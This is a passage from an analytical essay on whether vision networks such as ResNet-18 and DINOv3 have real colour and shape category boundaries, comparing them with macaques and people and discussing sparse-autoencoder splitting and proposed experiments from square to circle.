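Macaques recognise objects very well, and when they match pictures of objects, their mistakes closely resemble people's. *Visual Categorization* notes that the brain activity behind categorisation is also very similar in the two species. Garside and colleagues' macaques lived in groups with fruit and coloured toys. If these macaques lack shared colour categories, object recognition alone does not produce such categories in macaques, and De Vries and colleagues' explanation of animal and infant behaviour is at best incomplete.

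These findings conflict with the network results less than they seem to, because the two studies define a category differently. A stretched colour code can keep a read-out's boundaries in the same place, but Garside and colleagues would classify it as uneven spacing. If a network compared colours by distance, with the same noise everywhere, it would mistake one colour for another as often as the reverse, and their modelling would yield no categories. ResNet-18 might therefore fail their test even though it has seven boundaries.

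The macaques' hue circle was compressed around peach and teal and stretched near lime and lavender. A macaque that did De Vries and colleagues' task might well show two fairly stable boundaries, one at each stretch. Lime and lavender are the two ends of the axis on which only the short-wavelength cone signal varies, so the balance between long- and medium-wavelength signals changes sign there. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* (Xiao, Kavanau and colleagues, 2011) links this change of sign to the division between warm and cool colours, which colour words in many languages tend not to straddle. The paper also reports a matching two-way split in the responses of macaque visual cortex. The warm–cool division is a good candidate for a boundary that exists without language, but it is only one division, and the cone signals could produce it without any influence from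 objects.

Macaques and ResNet-18 have also done very different tasks. The macaques always had a perfect match to choose, whereas the network's read-outs had to assign new colours to the nearest of a few training colours. The macaques' colours were fairly pale and equal in luminance, with no good red or yellow, while the network was tested on the most saturated colours a screen can show. A null result with the macaques' colours is therefore weak evidence about a boundary between red and orange in the network's colours.

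Even people do not fully pass the invariance test when they have to act fast. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, including Gegenfurtner, 2026), participants struck approaching cubes with whichever of two coloured sabers matched better. The test hues were equally discriminable. When the researchers shifted the sabers and test hues towards one end of the range, people's blue–green and pink–purple boundaries moved part of the way with them. The point where people switched sabers moved in the same way among hues with no category boundary. The partly fixed boundaries in ResNet-18 are therefore no less stable than people's in a comparable task, but they are weaker evidence for categories than De Vries and colleagues supposed.

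Researchers could remove most of these differences by swapping the tasks. They could train macaques to match a few sample colours, then mix in new hues without rewarding either answer, and repeat this with shifted samples. For ResNet-18, they could add noise to the activations, have the network choose the closest of four colours, and fit Garside and colleagues' models to its errors. Garside and colleagues also used the monkeys' confusions to construct a hue scale on which macaques would on average show no bias. Since no language shaped that scale, it would be a useful reference for measuring a network's peaks.

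The networks that agree on colour boundaries mostly learned from the same photographs and the same object labels, whereas each monkey learned the distinctions it needed in its own life. When De Vries and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, it no longer divided the hue circle in a human-like way, although some of its boundaries stayed in place. Training several networks on the same photographs with different sets of object labels would be closer to the monkeys' situation. If their boundaries then fell in different places, as the macaque's private category suggests they might, the agreement between ordinary ImageNet networks would depend a good deal on the labels people chose.

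## What would such a boundary justify when a continuous concept is split into discrete features?

Suppose a network trained on ImageNet separates neighbouring hues five times as widely between green and blue as it does elsewhere. A researcher might then replace the continuous quantity "hue" with two features, "green" and "blue", and use them to explain what the network does. This is justified only if the peak in separation still appears when hue is measured on a reasonable scale, and if it comes from hue itself rather than something that varies with hue, such as luminance. The differences within green and within blue also have to be small, or at least irrelevant to whatever the researcher wants to explain.

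Those last conditions can fail even when the boundary is real. If the fast region is 10 degrees wide and green covers another 60 degrees, the activations move 50 units across the boundary and 60 units from one end of green to the other, so they vary more within the category than across its boundary.

### Four conclusions

The amount of evidence needed depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The table lists four possible conclusions, from weakest to strongest.

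| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Green" and "blue" are a convenient summary of what the network does | The two labels predict its outputs on new images nearly as well as the exact hue does | Different greens lead to clearly different outputs |
| The network uses the division in its own computation | Moving the activations across the boundary changes the outputs much more than an equally long move within green | Only the length of the move matters |
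| Other networks share the division | Networks with different architectures, photographs and labels have a boundary at the same hue | The boundary moves with the labels or the image format |
| The world divides there | The physical property itself changes abruptly at that point | The property varies smoothly |

A summary can be convenient without a discrimination peak. Cammarata's 45-degree limit for opposing curves was useful even though the neurons' responses fell off smoothly. Two colour labels can also predict a network's outputs well just because the test images contain typical greens and blues and hardly any turquoise.

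Comparing only categories makes it easy to misjudge how closely networks agree. Igali and Shamoi found that eleven networks scored about the same on categories but differed on graded colour structure. Akbarinia found that some networks had similar continuous responses even though their winning categories differed. Researchers therefore need to compare the positions and heights of the response peaks as well as the category maps.

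Even a division that every network shares may not exist in the world. All six language models in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* represented 99 and 100 as extra far apart, which comes from the way people write numbers. A network can also miss a division that does exist, if its activations change no faster at the freezing point of water than at other temperatures.

### Testing whether the network uses the division

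To find out whether a network uses a boundary, an experimenter has to change the network's activations and measure the effect on its output. For example, the experimenter could show the network a green object and, at a chosen layer, replace the part of the activations that carries hue with the corresponding part for another hue. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the effect is the change in the output probabilities.

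The moves should be equally long in activation space, not in degrees of hue. In the stretched code from the earlier explanation of invariance, a number *f* rises by 1 for each of 100 steps of colour, except between colours 45 and 55, where it rises by 9 per step. Moving from colour 10 to colour 40 therefore changes *f* by 30, and moving from 48.3 to 51.7 changes it by about the same amount. If the later layers respond in proportion to *f*, both moves will change the output about equally, and the boundary has no special role after the layer where it appears. If the short move across the boundary has a much larger effect, the later layers treat the two sides differently. Another check is to replace the activation for every green at the boundary's layer with the average activation for green. If the network still performs as well as before, it needs only the category at that layer, at least for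 the task tested.

The moves also have to follow the curve on which the network represents hue. If hue lies on a circle, the colour signal falls to 87 per cent of its normal strength at the midpoint of a straight line between two hues 60 degrees apart. A line between opposite hues passes through the centre, where there is no hue, so a sudden change in the output there could simply mean that the colour signal has vanished. Bhalla and colleagues similarly explain that changing a single feature of a sparse autoencoder often works badly because it pushes the activations off the curved surface instead of along it.

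A smooth change in a network's output does not rule out a division between two concepts. Days of the week are among the most discrete concepts, yet Llama's outputs changed smoothly when Bhalla and colleagues moved its activations from a typical "Wednesday" to a typical "Thursday". Output probabilities normally change smoothly when activations do, so to find a boundary, the experimenter has to measure whether most of the change happens in a short part of the path.

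An experiment by Fel and colleagues shows how the method might look in vision, although it does not carry out this test. They found one multi-dimensional feature for both cabbage and cauliflower in DINOv3, a vision network that learned without labels. They chose points along a path through this feature and generated an image for each one. The images changed smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, which suggests that no sharp division separates the two vegetables in that part of the network. The experiment does not show how later computations use the path.

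### What a cut discards, and where it discards least

The main case against discretising a concept is that a stretched code is still continuous. In the worked example, a researcher might call colours 10 and 40 both "green", but the network stores them 30 units apart, and later layers can use that difference. An account that mentions only "green" leaves the difference out. A taller peak wouldn't solve this problem unless the code were also flat within each category.

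Some cuts discard much less information about *f* than others. We can measure the loss by replacing each colour's value of *f* with the average for its category and calculating how much of the variance in *f* remains. The table shows the results for a single cut at each of several positions, assuming all colours are equally common.

| Cut at colour | Variance kept, stretched code | Variance kept, even code |
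|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 75% |
| 45 | 86% | 74% |
| 30 | 56% | 63% |
| 20 | 37% | 48% |

With the stretched code, a cut at 50 keeps two and a half times as much of the variance as a cut at 20. The middle is also the best place to cut the even code, but only because this range of colours has two ends. On an evenly spaced hue circle, which has no ends, rotating a set of cuts would not change the loss. Stretching part of the circle would make some positions better than others.

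Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal give a reason to expect such stretches in a network that has learned to separate categories, because learning expands the network's representation near category boundaries and contracts it elsewhere. The contraction matters as much as the expansion here, since it reduces the variation within each category that a label leaves out.

Whether a loss of 8 per cent is acceptable depends on the task. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Classifying images and marking out the objects in them hardly suffered until about a fifth of the variance was lost, but estimating depth needed about 90 per cent of the variance to retain 95 per cent of its accuracy. These figures describe the activations as a whole, but a task that depends on one quantity could fail after a small loss in that quantity, even if the rest were intact.

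I think the reply works for limited purposes. "Green" and "yellow" may be enough to explain why a network labels one fruit a lime and another a lemon, but not how it tells a ripening lime from an unripe one. The boundary shows where to split the concept if a split is needed, and the variance remaining within the categories shows how far to trust the result.

### From curve detectors to a single loop

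In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described curve detector neurons in InceptionV1 with gaps between their preferred orientations. Someone looking for natural divisions at the time could easily have mistaken these gaps in the analysis for boundaries in the network.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps. The network had already represented those orientations through combinations of neurons.

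Gorton also re-examined a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The sparse autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton increased the penalty on the features' activity, the feature for both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger. So how the autoencoder divided the curves depended partly on a setting Gorton chose.

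The closed loop in which Fel and colleagues found every orientation is more complex than a circle. About 59 per cent of its variance follows a pattern that repeats once per full turn of the curve, 18 per cent follows one that repeats twice, and 12 per cent follows one that repeats three times. The pattern that repeats twice is the same for a curve and for that curve turned through 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues explain that the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees because these neurons respond to this one part of a continuous code.

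This structure does not by itself provide boundaries for splitting orientation into discrete features. If each pattern traced a perfect circle, and the circles lay in planes at right angles to one another, the activations would move along the loop at a constant rate as orientation changed, and every orientation would be equally easy to distinguish from its neighbours. The real loop may be less regular. Measuring the distance between the activations for neighbouring orientations would show whether some are farther apart than others, but Fel and colleagues do not report this measurement.

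### Why sparse autoencoders split an even circle

A sparse autoencoder gives each of its directions a strength of zero or more. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstructed activations plus a penalty on these strengths, so that only a few directions are active at once.

This penalty can split a continuous quantity even when the network represents it evenly. Suppose hue lies on a circle of radius 1, and the sparse autoencoder has *n* directions spaced evenly around it. A hue that matches a direction needs a total strength of 1. A hue halfway between two directions needs both, with a total strength of 1/cos(180°/*n*), which is 1.41 for 4 directions, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Adding directions lowers the penalty, so training favors dividing the circle further even though it has no boundaries.

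Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on this kind of circle. With 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature was active on its own arc, and the loss kept falling gradually as features were added, until there were dozens. A set of "hue features" that cover different parts of the circle is therefore no evidence that the network itself divides hue.

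However, splitting is not inevitable. When Michaud and colleagues also let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the sparse autoencoders stopped dividing the shape into arcs, and adding more items soon stopped helping. Real activations may vary in strength in this way, but Michaud and colleagues leave open how often sparse autoencoders split continuous quantities too much in practice.

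Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the language model Llama 3.1 and examined how the features responded to years. Most of the autoencoders learned some features that followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Each feature's response rose and fell smoothly, and neighbouring features overlapped. For days of the week, different types of autoencoder divided the same space along differently shaped lines, and the shapes reflected the mathematical assumptions built into each type.

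### Do the splits fall at the network's own boundaries?

None of these studies checks whether the edges of the features fall where the network discriminates best. A feature for the 1980s could exist without any jump between 1989 and 1990, although such a jump would resemble the stretch where numbers gain a digit. Testing for one would require measuring the distances between neighbouring years to see whether they peak at the turn of each decade.

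Even if a stretch exists, the tool may not place an edge there. Suppose a simplified tool replaces each activation in the worked example with the nearest of a few typical values, chosen to minimise the squared error. With two values, it cuts the stretched code at colour 50, in the middle of the stretch. With three, it cuts at about 46 and 54, whereas it would cut an even code at 33 and 67. The stretch affects where the cuts fall, but with three values the colours in the stretch form their own category instead of being split at 50.

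To apply the logic of the shifted read-outs here, an experimenter could train many sparse autoencoders on an object-recognition network, varying their sizes and random starting weights. The experimenter would then record the hues at which each autoencoder's most active feature changes. If these hues were spread evenly around the circle, the splits would come from the autoencoders. If they clustered around the peaks in the network's distance curve, or consistently on either side of them, the splits would reflect the network's geometry.

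### Overlapping units and curves

One alternative to sharp categories is a set of overlapping units, each of which responds most strongly to a preferred value. Suppose six units prefer hues 60 degrees apart, and each unit's response falls linearly from 1 at its preferred hue to 0 at its neighbours' preferred hues. A hue of 20 degrees then produces a response of 0.67 in the unit for 0 degrees and 0.33 in the unit for 60 degrees, and the exact hue can be recovered from these two responses. Recording only which unit responds most strongly would give every hue between −30 and 30 degrees the same label.

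Neuroscientists have long described groups of neurons in this way, and Bhalla and colleagues note that the features of their sparse autoencoders resemble such a family. The units can keep names such as "red" and "yellow", as long as nobody interprets one in isolation. A researcher who changes only the "red" unit may produce a combination of responses that no real colour would cause.

The other alternative is to describe the whole quantity as a curve or surface. Fel and colleagues' tool assigns each concept a block of several directions. The block's overall strength shows whether the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version it is. For an image of a curved line, the same block would register both that there is a curved line and which way it faces.

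Grouping directions into blocks can also make the description shorter. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 blocks of three directions each, and ten blocks are active at a time. Specifying the active blocks takes about 111 bits, while specifying the same 30 directions individually from 30,000 takes about 338. The full comparison also counts the bits needed for the strengths, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. For DINOv3's activations, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

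That is a good argument against treating every direction as a separate concept, but a weaker one against discrete categories, since the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder also have continuous strengths. A single label such as "green" is much shorter than either description, and for some purposes it is accurate enough.

Dividing one continuous quantity very finely can cause a sparse autoencoder to miss other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an autoencoder with 100 million items, in which one common continuous quantity kept yielding small improvements as it received more items. Most of the items went to that quantity, so the autoencoder found only 3 million features in total. This result depends on assumed rates of improvement that nobody has established for real networks.

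A single description can also include both a curve and categories. A researcher could report hue as a position on a curve and mark where the curve is stretched and by how much. Readers who need categories could then split the curve at those marks without losing the positions of individual shades.

### Applying the argument to roundness

No published study appears to have measured how well a vision network discriminates shapes along a series from square to circle, though several experiments come close. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) showed object-recognition networks nine unfamiliar shapes that combined three outlines (tall, square or wide) with three kinds of detail (spiky, smooth or blocky). The networks' final layers grouped the shapes mostly by detail, as people do. Smooth and blocky shapes formed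 separate groups, but the experiment could not reveal a threshold between them because it included no intermediate shapes.

Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed networks shapes from an earlier study of monkey neurons, including irregular shapes with curved outlines and straight-edged versions of them. The deepest layers of networks trained on ImageNet were especially sensitive to the difference between curved and straight. This sensitivity matched how people sorted the shapes.

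One test in *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological experiments for neural networks, compares a slightly curved shape with a straight one and with a more strongly curved one. *MindSet* cites evidence that several networks are more sensitive to the change that makes the shape straight, mostly in their later layers. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* reports a similar sensitivity in people, including infants, when the two changes alter the same number of pixels.

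These results suggest a boundary between straight and curved, but three shapes are too few to establish one. If a network's response were log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the curvature, it would change by 0.69 as *c* goes from 0 to 1 and by 0.41 as *c* goes from 1 to 2. Such a network is more sensitive to changes in curvature near zero, but its response has no threshold.

The difference between straight and curved is more plausibly a division in the world than any boundary between hues. A straight edge looks straight from every viewpoint and a curved edge looks curved from almost every one, but the amount of curvature one sees changes with the viewpoint. A tilted coin, for example, projects an ellipse, and its edge looks straight only when seen exactly side-on. This would favour a boundary at the square end of the series, between shapes with straight sides and all the others, rather than in the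 middle, where people might switch from saying "square" to saying "round".

### A test from square to circle

The first decision is what counts as an equal step between a circle and a square. *Visualizing Squircular Implicit Surfaces* (2022) describes seven families of shapes between the two. The best-known is the superellipse, |*x*|^*p* + |*y*|^*p* = *r*^*p*, which is a circle when *p* is 2 and approaches a square as *p* increases. *Revolvable Indoor Panoramas Using a Rectified Azimuthal Projection* (2012) uses another family, due to Fernandez-Guasti, *x*² + *y*² − (*s*²/*k*²)*x*²*y*² = *k*², which is a circle when *s* is 0 and a square when *s* is 1.

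The table shows how far the corner has moved outwards, as a share of its total movement from circle to square. The superellipses are equally spaced in 1/*p* because *p* has no upper limit.

| Position on the scale, from circle to square | Corner's progress, Fernandez-Guasti's family | Corner's progress, superellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 22% |
| 50% | 9% | 46% |
| 75% | 23% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

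A network whose response changed evenly as the corner moved would show a huge peak near the square on Fernandez-Guasti's scale and almost none on the superellipse scale. The superellipse is therefore the better starting point, but the experimenter should repeat the test on a second family of shapes and report only peaks that appear in both.

Human judgements offer another scale. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* used flower-like shapes that ran from round to spiky, and adjusted the steps until participants could tell neighbouring shapes apart 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Such a scale would show whether a network is more categorical about shape than people are. The shapes also had constant area, which is sensible here because a square has 27 per cent more area than a circle of the same width.

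Image resolution limits what the test can show near the square. If a superellipse is 160 pixels wide, the middle half of each side bends by only about half a pixel when *p* is 5, which is 60 per cent of the way along the scale. Beyond that point, the sides are practically straight and the main change is in the corners. A boundary between straight and curved might therefore appear well before the mathematical square. Larger images would move that boundary closer to the square, which would help to identify its cause.

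With, say, 41 shapes along the scale, the experimenter would measure the distance between the activations for each neighbouring pair, in several layers, and divide it by the corresponding distance in the untrained network. Each shape should appear in various sizes, positions, colours and rotations. Rotation changes the image of a square but not that of a circle, so averaging the activations over all rotations would blend the responses to differently rotated squares. It is better to measure the distances at each rotation separately and then average them.

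The experimenter would then train read-outs on two shapes at a time, shift both shapes along the scale, and record where each read-out switches answers.

| Distance curve, relative to the untrained network | Shifted read-outs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow peak | They switch near the peak whenever it lies between the training shapes | One threshold |
| Two or more narrow peaks | They switch near each peak when it alone lies between the training shapes | Several thresholds |
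| Steady rise towards one end | They switch closer to that end than halfway, and the switch moves with the training shapes | Uneven sensitivity, but no threshold |
| Flat | They switch about halfway between the training shapes | No threshold |

Several thresholds would be easy to miss if the training shapes were widely spaced. If two equal stretched regions lie between the training shapes, the halfway point in the activations falls between those regions, where the activations change evenly. The switch then moves freely, as it would if the network had no threshold. Training on closer pairs, with only one stretched region between them, avoids this mistake.

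One threshold would justify at most a pair of features such as "round" and "square", and the intervention described above would test whether later layers use that division. Several thresholds would justify intermediate categories, perhaps including "rounded square". With no threshold, a position on a curve would be a better description, and any definition of "round" would be a convention, like Cammarata's 45 degrees.

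The experimenter should then repeat the test with photographs or realistic drawings of objects. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* found that one human brain region responded more to curved textures and objects and another to angular ones, but neither showed a significant preference for arrays of plain circles or diamonds. If networks behave similarly, finding no threshold with simple outlines would not rule out a threshold for the roundness of real objects.
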